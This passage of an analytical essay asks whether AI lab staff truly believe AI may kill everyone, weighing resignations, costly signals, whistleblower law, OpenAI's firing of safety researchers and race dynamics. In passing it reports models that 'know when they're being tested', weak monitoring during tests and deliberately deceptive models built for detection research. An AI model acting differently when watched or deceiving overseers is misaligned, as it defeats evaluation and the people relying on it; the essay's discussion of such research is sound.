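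The letter is mild. Its signatories warned that AI might advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", but they did not mention extinction, and they asked for the ability to slow down rather than a slowdown. Signing carried little risk when Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed too. The number of signatures also doesn't show what share of the workforce agreed, because the letter records nothing about those who declined.

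Seventy-six signatories added personal comments, and some of these went further. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and thought people had to coordinate "to survive". Matthew Rahtz, who works at Google and had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities, called the recent pace of progress a shock. These comments do not seem meant to sell a product. Staff with shares stand to gain if their employer seems formidable, but one engineer's comment would barely affect the share price and could easily annoy a manager.

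Critics with the more serious doubts about staff assume that the warnings are sincere. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, considers the staff's fear sincere but ideological, so he objects to their judgement rather than their honesty. The strongest evidence of honesty comes from people who gave up something of their own, as Coxon did when he left his equity behind.

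## What a resignation or a disclosure shows

Most people find Coxon's lost shares more persuasive than his posts, and economic theory explains fairly precisely why they should. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models when talk alone is informative. A sender knows something, a receiver must act on it, and the receiver's choice affects them both. The sender can say anything without penalty. In equilibrium, he divides the range of possible facts into bands and reveals only which band the truth lies in. The further apart the two sides' interests are, the less he reveals. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything if both sides want the same thing, but the receiver learns nothing if one side's gain is the other's loss, a result game theorists call babbling.

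A researcher who warns the public about AI falls somewhere in between. The researcher's interests overlap a good deal with the audience's, since nobody wants to die. But a researcher who wants a ban has a reason to overstate the danger, one with shares to sell may have a reason to understate it, and readers often can't tell which kind of researcher they are reading. The warning that AI "could kill us all" is about as vague as the model predicts for such a speaker.

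*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed how an act can be more informative than words. In its example, employers can't see which applicants are productive. A productive worker is worth 2 units of pay and an unproductive one 1. Each unit of schooling costs the productive worker 0.5 and the unproductive worker 1. If employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else, the productive worker spends 0.75 to gain 1, so he goes to school. The unproductive worker would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain, so he doesn't. Employers can then identify the productive workers by their schooling, even if it taught them nothing.

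Macmillan's textbook chapter *Signaling to Solve Asymmetric Information Problems* explains that a signal works only if it costs some types of sender less than others. A high cost alone is not enough. If schooling cost everyone 0.75, everyone would get it and employers would learn nothing from the diploma.

How much a resignation shows about a person's sincerity depends on everything he loses by quitting minus everything he gains. Someone who sincerely believes AI could kill his family loses his pay, but he no longer has to help build it. Someone who doesn't believe this loses the same pay without that relief, so quitting leaves him worse off. But both can also gain fame, and if a viral post is worth more than the job, people who don't believe the warning at all will resign too.

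The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2009 that people protect themselves against manipulation by checking whether a speaker's actions fit the beliefs he professes. Someone who calls a strange mushroom safe is more convincing if he then eats it, although a person who really believes it is safe loses nothing by doing so. Henrich called such acts credibility-enhancing displays, and used them to help explain how martyrdom and animal sacrifice spread religious belief. The same habit makes people uneasy about a man who says AI may kill everyone and then goes back to work on it. But martyrs have died for religions that contradict one another, so even the greatest sacrifice for a belief can't show that it is true.

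### What each kind of act can prove

Outsiders can learn almost nothing from a researcher's unexplained resignation, because the reason could be fear, boredom or a better offer. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project in 1944 and did not publish his reasons until 1985. Even a wave of quiet exits is hard to interpret. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that the company had lost about half of its staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. He suspected, though he could not speak for all of them, that they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI but not ready "to handle all that entails".

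Someone who resigns publicly gives a reason for accepting the loss, so the resignation can be strong evidence that they believe that reason. Coxon did not disclose specific wrongdoing or danger known from inside Anthropic, which is what whistleblowing means, although Axios published his interview as *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what competition would do later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He called the laboratories' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, he did not call it fake.

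Coxon mostly reported his colleagues' fears and made a forecast. His one observation from the job was that models "know when they're being tested", which he described as a daily fact of working with them. Outsiders can check that, and Anthropic told investors much the same thing in its prospectus seven weeks later.

Motives matter much less when someone discloses specific facts. The economics paper *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker can withhold information but can't falsify it. A genuine internal document proves just as much if the employee who leaked it wanted revenge.

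One report about OpenAI could become evidence of this kind. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which twenty House Democrats repeated this account from *The New York Times*. If emails or minutes confirm it, they will show how OpenAI treated a warning, whatever the two employees think about extinction. They still won't show that superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet, would kill anyone.

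People who speak out and stay usually lose the least. Lichtenberg records that Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Agreeing becomes less risky as more colleagues do it. Hubinger was among the first, though, and his admission that there is no plan yet reflects poorly on his own team, and people seldom invent their own failures. Current employees can also keep observing the company from inside, while what former employees know goes out of date.

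### What the leavers gave up

Coxon told Axios that Anthropic employees' first shares vest, or become theirs, after six months, and he left after four. If he had stayed quiet for two more months, he could have collected those shares and then resigned with the same message. He hasn't said what they were worth. He also said he was leaving the industry, which may cost a 27-year-old with his experience far more than those first shares.

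Two facts count on the other side. First, Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI, so he still has a financial interest in the industry. But the temporary ban he has suggested would hurt OpenAI as well, so if anything this interest gives him a reason not to suggest it. Second, and harder to dismiss, his post reached more than 100 million views within days, and an ambitious person might give up two months of vesting for an audience that size. He could hardly have expected it, however, since Sharma's resignation post seven months earlier had drawn about one million views.

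Kokotajlo took a larger and better documented risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that when he left OpenAI in 2024, he had to choose between nearly $2 million in vested shares and his freedom to criticise the company. OpenAI wanted him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it, and he refused. He later said the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He didn't lose the money in the end, because OpenAI backed down after the press reported on its exit agreements. His refusal is still just as strong a sign of sincerity, because he expected to lose the shares when he made it. Of these cases, his is probably the best evidence of sincerity.

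Hinton gave up much less money. He was 75 when he left Google in May 2023, after a decade there, and Axios presumes that researchers who left Google over safety did so after their stock had vested. But he risked his reputation by warning people about the technology that had made him famous and admitting that he had been wrong to think general AI was decades away. His exit is good evidence that he was worried about AI, but it is no evidence of misconduct at Google, which he said had acted very responsibly.

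It is less clear what Mrinank Sharma's resignation shows. He led Anthropic's safeguards research team and had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, so he was well placed to describe a specific danger. Instead, his letter of February 2026 said the world was in peril "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from a series of interconnected crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself, at Anthropic and in society. He hoped to explore a degree in poetry. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* mocked this, a little cruelly. Sharma was probably sincere, but a resignation can only support the claim made with it, and he didn't claim that AI was likely to kill everyone.

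Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, made a much more specific statement, but it cost him nothing. The day after Coxon's post, according to Zeteo, he wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance that humanity survives. Nobody can sell him that chance, so he will never have to give up his equity for it, and someone who didn't believe the statement could have written it too. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would really do it once Anthropic's share sale brought in billions. The question is slightly unfair, since destroying shares makes nobody safer and keeping them breaks no promise. Giving a large part of the proceeds to safety research would come closer to the sacrifice he described.

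People also leave laboratories for reasons that have little to do with extinction, such as exhaustion, a falling-out with a manager, or a wish to join or start a rival. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI in 2024, and Sutskever founded his own AI company. Anthropic itself began when a group of OpenAI staff quit to form it in 2021 (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Someone who moves from one frontier laboratory to another may well be afraid of AI, but the move mainly shows that they think their old employer was building it badly, not that nobody should build it.

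People can also leave a company so that their warnings are taken more seriously. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024. He complained that the company had placed increasingly tight limits on what he could publish. According to Fortune (2024), he also hoped that warnings would carry more weight from outside, because people often dismiss industry warnings as hype. He was right about that, but an insincere person could leave for the same reason.

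### Why so few insiders disclose anything

Coxon reports that many staff are frightened, but there is no steady stream of leaked documents, partly because staff are bound by contracts. Confidentiality agreements forbid staff to reveal what they know, and non-disparagement agreements can forbid criticism that reveals nothing secret.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat reprinted. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms, to create a way for staff to raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who go public after other channels have failed. Six of the thirteen signed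 anonymously.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety and security committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Such a hotline may work well for a complaint about a careless team, but it is less useful for a complaint about the company's whole strategy, because the people who chose the strategy would have to act on the complaint.

The law does little to protect employees who warn about the dangers of AI, because it mostly covers reports of rule-breaking. Building a very capable model is legal, even if the person building it thinks it could kill everyone. Federal law does protect government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. But as Sayidali and colleagues explain, protections for private-sector workers generally cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only reports of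 illegality. If an OpenAI engineer had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and told a government agency, it is unclear whether any law would have stopped OpenAI from firing him.

California has gone further than most states with Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI. It protects staff who report a danger only if the danger is "catastrophic", meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed eligibility. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which might exclude a pretraining researcher like Coxon.

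The main proposal before Congress is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect private-sector employees who report serious dangers from AI or breaches of federal law. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay. More than a year later, the bill was still in committee, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026).

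In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text again, this time as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July over an unrelated matter, the handling of the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). In mid-November Democrats were still fighting over a provision on weapons technology shared with Israel (Ioanes, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*, 2026). A separate House bill from 9 October would protect people who report wrongdoing at any company under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction (Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026).

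Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support Grassley's bill but list gaps in its protection. It covers reports to a manager, a regulator or a member of Congress, but not disclosures to the public, even when the danger is imminent or every other channel has failed. It requires that the company failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger but doesn't define an appropriate response, so an employer could cite almost any response as a defence. It doesn't mention shares, which are often the largest thing a senior employee has to lose, or immigration status, which many foreign researchers keep quiet to protect. It also leaves out researchers at independent organisations who test models under an agreement with a laboratory.

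### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report. OpenAI gave no further details.

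The researchers give a different account. Korbak was a point of contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that the company objected to the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems' reasoning readable to humans. He says that he removed sensitive details from anything he shared, and that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had made accessible to her, and reported it within minutes. These details appear in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. Koch, Turner and Scorah help AI whistleblowers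 and are plainly on the researchers' side.

More of OpenAI's possible reasoning came out later in the month. The company had reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found that they used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an independent AI safety group. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs. People at the company were also nervous because an OpenAI engineer had been arrested, accused of bugging a room where executives met. The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside OpenAI.

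An outsider can't settle this. A leaker would use disappearing messages, but plenty of people who worry about security use them too, and any messages that might have shown whether the three leaked anything may no longer exist. The two accounts also contradict each other less than they seem to, because if OpenAI's rules on "sensitive" information were broad enough, a researcher could break them while doing what he took to be his job and without revealing a real secret. OpenAI has made a serious accusation and published no evidence for it, which counts against it. In its favour, model designs are extremely valuable, and a company can't easily prove a leak in public without describing what leaked.

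The three say they did nothing outside the mandates of their jobs, so by their own account they weren't the "apparent whistleblowers" that the House Democrats' letter called them. They also didn't choose to make a sacrifice, as Coxon and Kokotajlo did, so the dismissals are little evidence of how strongly they believe that AI is dangerous. In 2024 OpenAI had fired two other safety researchers over alleged leaks, as The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports. Remaining staff who can't tell which account of the dismissals is true will probably talk less to outsiders, so their silence is now even weaker evidence that they have nothing to report.

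### Putting numbers on leaving and staying

Likelihood ratios show how much more a resignation reveals about a person's sincerity than a decision to stay. Suppose that in a given year 2% of the people at a laboratory who sincerely believe in the danger resign publicly over it, and that 0.5% of everyone else does the same for other reasons, such as attention or a grudge. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. A public resignation is then four times as likely from a believer (2 ÷ 0.5), so it multiplies the odds that the person is sincere by 4. Staying is nearly as likely from a believer (98%) as from anyone else (99.5%), so it barely changes the odds, multiplying them by about 0.98 (98 ÷ 99.5).

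Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 people who believe the warnings and 1,000 who don't, and in a year 20 believers and 5 others resign publicly. Believers then make up 80% of those who resign and 49.6% of those who stay (980 of 1,975). Someone who started with a 50% estimate that a particular researcher believes the warnings should raise it to 80% if she resigns publicly, and barely change it if she stays.

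This result depends on the assumed rates, and other assumptions change it a great deal:

| Assumption | Believers who resign | Others who resign | Resigning multiplies the odds by | Staying multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | 0.5% | 4 | 0.98 |
| Leaving costs a fortune | 1% | 0.05% | 20 | 0.99 |
| Leaving brings fame | 2% | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| Contracts and fear deter nearly everyone | 0.2% | 0.05% | 4 | 0.998 |
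| Most believers feel they must leave | 60% | 0.5% | 120 | 0.40 |

The second row shows Spence's condition. A large financial loss deters some believers but a much greater share of nonbelievers, so the few resignations that still happen are stronger evidence of belief. Kokotajlo's refusal fits this row. In the third row, a resignation is no evidence of belief, because leaving has become as attractive to people who don't believe the warning as to people who do. Coxon's success may have moved real resignations somewhat closer to this case. The next researcher to resign with a thread about extinction will know how large the audience can be, so that resignation will be somewhat weaker evidence unless the researcher gives up more.

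Critics who say that staff would quit if they believed the warnings are assuming something like the last row. If 60% of believers would leave within a year, the chance that a researcher who stayed is sincere would fall from 50% to about 29%. The critics' argument is valid, but it depends on that high figure, and a believer may have reasons to stay, such as expecting a less careful person to take the job. Public resignations have been so rare that the fourth row is probably closest to the truth, unless hardly anyone at the laboratories is a believer.

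The numbers in the table also apply only to the person who resigns and don't measure how many colleagues share the fear. In a laboratory of 5,000 people, the starting case would produce about 25 public resignations a year if nobody believed the warning and about 100 if everyone did. At least one resignation is almost certain either way, so the number of resignations is better evidence of how widespread the fear is than a single resignation, however many people read about it.

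## Why people who believe the warning keep building

Many people who read Coxon's post noticed that most of his colleagues then went back to work, and concluded that they couldn't really believe it. Their argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who thought their work might kill everyone would stop doing it.
2. Most of the people building AI haven't stopped.
3. So most of them don't think it might kill everyone.

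The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second is true, but the first is weak because "their work might kill everyone" is ambiguous. It could mean that the technology might kill everyone, whoever builds it, or that this particular person's work makes that more likely. In their September posts, Hubinger and Marks wrote that the technology might kill everyone, but not that their own jobs made it more likely, which is the belief that would give them an obvious reason to quit.

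Suppose two engineers, Maya and Tom, each think there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone if they leave. Maya works on safety, and thinks that by staying she lowers the chance to 9.999%. Tom makes training faster, and thinks that by staying he raises it to 10.001%. Each of them is weighing the same quantity:

effect of staying = risk if I stay − risk if I leave

The effect is a thousandth of a percentage point either way, which equals 80,000 expected deaths (0.00001 × 8 billion people). If both care only about saving lives, Maya should stay and Tom should quit, even though they agree completely about how dangerous AI is.

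A selfish engineer with Tom's beliefs might stay too. He faces a 10% chance of being killed by AI whether he works there or not. His job adds one in 100,000 to that, which is roughly an average American's chance of dying on the roads in a month. Plenty of people would accept that added risk for an AI lab's salary.

Nobody can measure an effect this small. If Maya's estimate is wrong by two thousandths of a percentage point, she is in Tom's position without knowing it. Her reasons for thinking she helps therefore matter a great deal, as does anything that might bias her judgement.

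People can believe in the danger without thinking that violence is right or would help. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, reports a more extreme form of the argument, that true believers would be bombing data centres instead of posting. This doesn't follow, because no attacker could destroy every data centre, and an attack would hurt people and discredit everyone asking for a treaty.

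### A less careful rival would get there first

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, is the best-known person to give this reason. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He thought the recipe for building AI was too simple to suppress, and that authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped.

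Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that even if everyone who shares his fears left the industry, he expects AI would slow down only slightly and the world would be worse off on balance. He thinks too many of the people involved don't believe in the risk or don't mind it. If Anthropic withdrew, he thinks, they would be delighted to have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting. For that reason he rejects the prisoner's dilemma that people who worry about AI often picture, in which every lab would like to slow down but none dares to go first.

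*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma. In a security dilemma, one country's defensive steps look like aggression to another, which then arms itself. An American company that races because China might win gives Chinese companies the same reason to race.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that China is the real motive. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that nobody gave this reason when OpenAI began, and that anyone who feared both outcomes would at least raise the possibility of a treaty. They are right that nobody cited China then, but the race argument is as old as OpenAI. In a 2015 email to Musk, Altman argued that someone other than Google should get there first.

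Karnofsky's description of his competitors fits 2026 less well than it fitted 2025. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the staff who signed July's letter acknowledged that no laboratory could ease off alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording, and that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest". He may not mean it, but it is what people stuck in a prisoner's dilemma would say. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he thinks the chief executives are desperate for something to defuse the race but generally don't believe anything can, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. If he is right, the race depends partly on the executives' guess about what others would agree to, which may be wrong.

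### Someone else would take the job

Elon Musk once called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, then founded an AI company. Yudkowsky and Soares quote him as saying that he dragged his feet until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not", and decided he would rather be a participant than a spectator. Many engineers could make the same argument about their own jobs. It depends on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same work if one person refused it.

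The high salaries at AI laboratories are the best evidence against the argument that a researcher who quits would simply be replaced. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who has interviewed many of the laboratories' researchers off the record, told Zershaaneh Qureshi that very few people can build frontier AI, and that salaries show how scarce they are. A company wouldn't pay a fortune for somebody it could easily replace. The replacement also has to leave another job, which someone else must then fill, so the industry usually loses some expertise when a researcher leaves, even if every job is filled.

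How easily a laboratory can replace people who quit also depends on how many leave at once. It can replace one pretraining researcher fairly easily, but it would struggle to replace two hundred who left in the same month. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Coxon called on other staff to rethink their work.

Philosophers worked through this argument long before anyone applied it to AI. In a 1973 critique of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George who is in poor health and can't find work. The strain of supporting him and their small children falls on his wife. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague says that the work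 will go on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who will pursue it with more zeal.

A utilitarian will probably tell George to take the job, since his family gains and the weapons are developed more slowly. Williams objected that George has a special responsibility for what he himself does that he doesn't have for what the other man would do. Williams also thought that George's opposition to the weapons is part of who he is, so requiring him to set it aside whenever someone else's plans change which choice has the best consequences attacks his integrity.

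George's choice would reflect his ethics as much as his beliefs, so nobody who knew the story would take his accepting the job as approval of chemical weapons, or his refusing it as a sign that he expected fewer of them. A researcher's choice to stay at Anthropic is just as ambiguous.

The comparison gives less support to people who make models more capable. George would slow the weapons work only because he would do the job less eagerly than the other man. A frightened researcher who trains models as fast and as well as anyone else can't use that defence and would need to point to some other benefit, such as influence over how the company uses the models.

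Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" deals with a related excuse, that one person's share is too small to matter. Glover imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans to eat. If each bandit steals one bowl, each has plainly harmed somebody. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, the whole village still goes hungry, but every bandit can say he made no difference because no villager could notice the loss of one bean. Glover divided up the harm and held each bandit responsible for a hundredth of it.

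By that reasoning, a thousand engineers like Tom would together raise the risk by one percentage point, or 80 million expected deaths, and each would be responsible for 80,000 of them. But Glover's principle doesn't answer the argument that someone else would do the work anyway. If an identical engineer would replace Tom the next day, his leaving would save nobody, and there would be no difference in expected deaths to divide. Anyone who still thinks Tom should leave needs a reason more like Williams's.

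### What people can do only from inside

Maya's defence is that safety research needs the strongest models. Karnofsky told Wiblin that a company can reduce some risks only if it is competitive at the frontier. For instance, its researchers can deliberately train a model to be deceptive, then test whether their methods detect the deception. They can also look for protections cheap enough that rivals will copy them. He compares this with campaigns for farm animals, where activists got further by pressing companies for cheap improvements than by seeking new laws.

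This is a good reason for some people to work at a laboratory, but it depends on other people there doing more dangerous work. A company stays at the frontier by building ever more capable models, and each one creates new safety work. Safety researchers who need the latest model therefore rely on colleagues like Tom to keep building new ones.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had this problem in mind when he joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. He had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he wrote extensively about how AI might escape human control. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave a "double-digit" probability that AI will destroy humanity's entire future. He thought nobody had an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that Anthropic itself had a serious chance of playing an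 important part in the catastrophe. He wrote that a wiser world would not yet allow any company to try to build superintelligence.

He went to Anthropic because he thought he might do more good there than elsewhere, though he wasn't sure. He thinks the company probably does more good than harm, and that he could be right to work there even if it doesn't. He admits that new employees should normally expect to strengthen whatever an organisation is already doing, so anyone who joins a harmful one needs a specific reason to think their own work is different. He also grants that Anthropic employs too many of the people who worry about AI, which may make them think alike and hesitate to criticise it.

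One reader replied that the essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". This repeats the first premise of the argument from conduct, that people who believed the warning would stop building. Carlsmith is a counterexample. He had published his fears for years before Anthropic paid him anything, so the salary can't have produced them. A critic could claim instead that *most* believers would stop, but to show that, the critic needs a way to identify believers that doesn't depend on whether they stopped.

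Other people join because they hope to change what a company does. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, and returned in September 2026 as a director of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the danger significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He is a weaker counterexample than Carlsmith because he isn't building models, but he did respond to his fear by getting more involved with the company.

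His position has some formal power. The OpenAI Foundation put him on its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across the company, and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. One reader of his statement quoted an agreement with California's attorney general that lets the committee halt the release of a model. Another pointed out that most of the danger comes from training a model and using it internally, before any release. Formal power can also fail in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

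The harshest comment came from someone who had resigned from Constellation, a centre for AI safety researchers, over the appointment. This critic thought that AI companies had captured the safety field, and that Christiano had in effect promised not to speak frankly about them. Christiano confirmed in the same discussion that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement in 2021, which included a promise not to disparage the company, and that he hadn't mentioned it publicly. He also said he owned no OpenAI shares, which makes it harder to attribute his decision to money, though insiders can lose their independence for other reasons.

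OpenAI's record gives insiders limited encouragement. In 2024 the company created a mission alignment team to promote its stated aim of benefiting all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company later moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made its leader "chief futurist". Those seven people may still have achieved something, but a team is a poor check on managers who can dissolve it.

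### The benefits, and the hope of ending the danger

Goedecke describes another motive that outsiders often miss. Many researchers think that an AI powerful enough to end humanity would also be powerful enough to save it. Some also expect a winner-takes-all race, in which the first self-improving system pulls so far ahead that it can stop every other project. A researcher who believed this and trusted their own laboratory would want to work day and night because they were afraid.

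Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, treats these hopes as a "technological salvation ideology". He thinks the laboratories could stop developing their most dangerous kind of agent, which runs unsupervised for days with hacking tools, and lose almost no revenue. In his view, they continue because they hope this work will lead to superintelligence. He probably underrates how much customers will pay for AI that works unattended, but his account of the laboratories' motive is plausible, since people who expect either salvation or destruction might well keep building.

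A laboratory that hopes to end the danger by coming first will protect people only if it can also control what it has built. Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan for that yet, and without one, the winning laboratory would only face the danger before anyone else did.

Ordinary benefits, such as cures for diseases, are a reason to build the technology eventually, but a much weaker reason to hurry. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the eight billion alive. On the most generous assumption, that superintelligence would end all death on the day it arrived, those people would die because of a year's delay. Even if future generations count for nothing, the delay would still reduce expected deaths if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.2%. Carlsmith thinks that waiting at least a few years would probably be better even for an entirely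 selfish person. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else might build it anyway.

### How defensible choices add up to a race

Suppose there are five laboratories, and the leaders of each think their own is more careful than the rest. Each leadership team estimates the chance of catastrophe as follows, with invented numbers:

| What the other four do | We keep building | We stop |
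|---|---|---|
| Keep building | 10% | 10.5% |
| Stop | 4% | 2% |

As long as the others keep building, each of the five teams lowers the risk by half a percentage point by staying in the race, because a careful competitor does some good. So all five stay, and the world faces a 10% risk when it could have faced 2%. This can happen even if none of them is greedy or doubts the danger.

In this example, no team would want to build alone, because if the other four stopped, stopping too would cut the risk from 4% to 2%. An agreement to stop would therefore hold as long as each team could see that the others were keeping it. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Money can turn it into a true prisoner's dilemma. A company willing to accept two extra percentage points of risk to have the whole market to itself will break the agreement, so somebody has to enforce it. Karnofsky objects that some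 rivals would build no matter what anyone else did. With even one such rival, the teams can't reach the bottom row unless a government can make that rival stop.

Karnofsky accepts that people should sometimes act as they would want everyone like them to act. For example, nobody should drop litter on the grounds that one wrapper makes no difference. He denies that this applies to AI, because he thinks his decision to leave would tell us almost nothing about what people at other companies would do. Carlsmith agrees that some competitors would continue regardless. The July letter suggests that more people at rival firms think alike than Karnofsky supposed, though signing a letter is far easier than stopping work.

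The table also shows a weakness in the race argument. Each of the five teams thinks it is more careful than the others, and at most one can be right. The least careful team would probably make the world safer by stopping, but its staff can defend their work with the same argument as everyone else.

The argument also keeps leading people to start competing companies. Altman wanted a laboratory that wasn't Google, and a group of his employees later left to form Anthropic. Each step may have seemed like the safer choice to the people who took it, but it gave everyone else one more company to fear.

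### Less flattering explanations

Some people stay because the work is well paid and exciting. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an OpenAI researcher may expect somebody to destroy the world whether or not the researcher quits, and meanwhile earns a six- or seven-figure salary and has a chance of fame. Sun found researchers who wanted to secure their own future in case AI leaves most people in a "permanent underclass". Musk has said that even if AI weren't going to be good for humanity, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen".

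One influential figure told Sun he was far more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what happens to humans next year. Someone with that attitude could fully believe the warning without being much troubled by it, though Sun doesn't think the attitude is common inside the AI labs.

Yudkowsky and Soares think people overrate money as an explanation, and they put more weight on habit. Engineers generally design a bridge so that its chance of serious failure over fifty years is below one in 100,000, while AI researchers mention double-digit percentage chances of catastrophe in conversation. Professionals have become used to needless danger before. Deaths under anaesthesia stayed at more than a hundred times today's rate for over two decades, probably because anaesthetists thought their record was already good by medical standards.

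Motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusion they want to be true, is harder to rule out. Karnofsky's wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, so he has a large financial stake in it. He may be right about the race, but it would be painful for him to conclude that Anthropic was making things worse. His argument also depends on estimates of how rivals would behave, which are easy to bias without noticing.

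All these explanations are compatible with sincere fear. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier suggests one that is not fully compatible with it. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he distinguishes beliefs that guide what people do from beliefs they merely profess. In 2016, for example, a rumour spread that powerful people were holding children captive in a Washington pizzeria. One man turned up with a rifle, but most people who said they believed the rumour did nothing, and at least one left the restaurant a one-star review. Anyone who really expected to find children there would at least have called the police.

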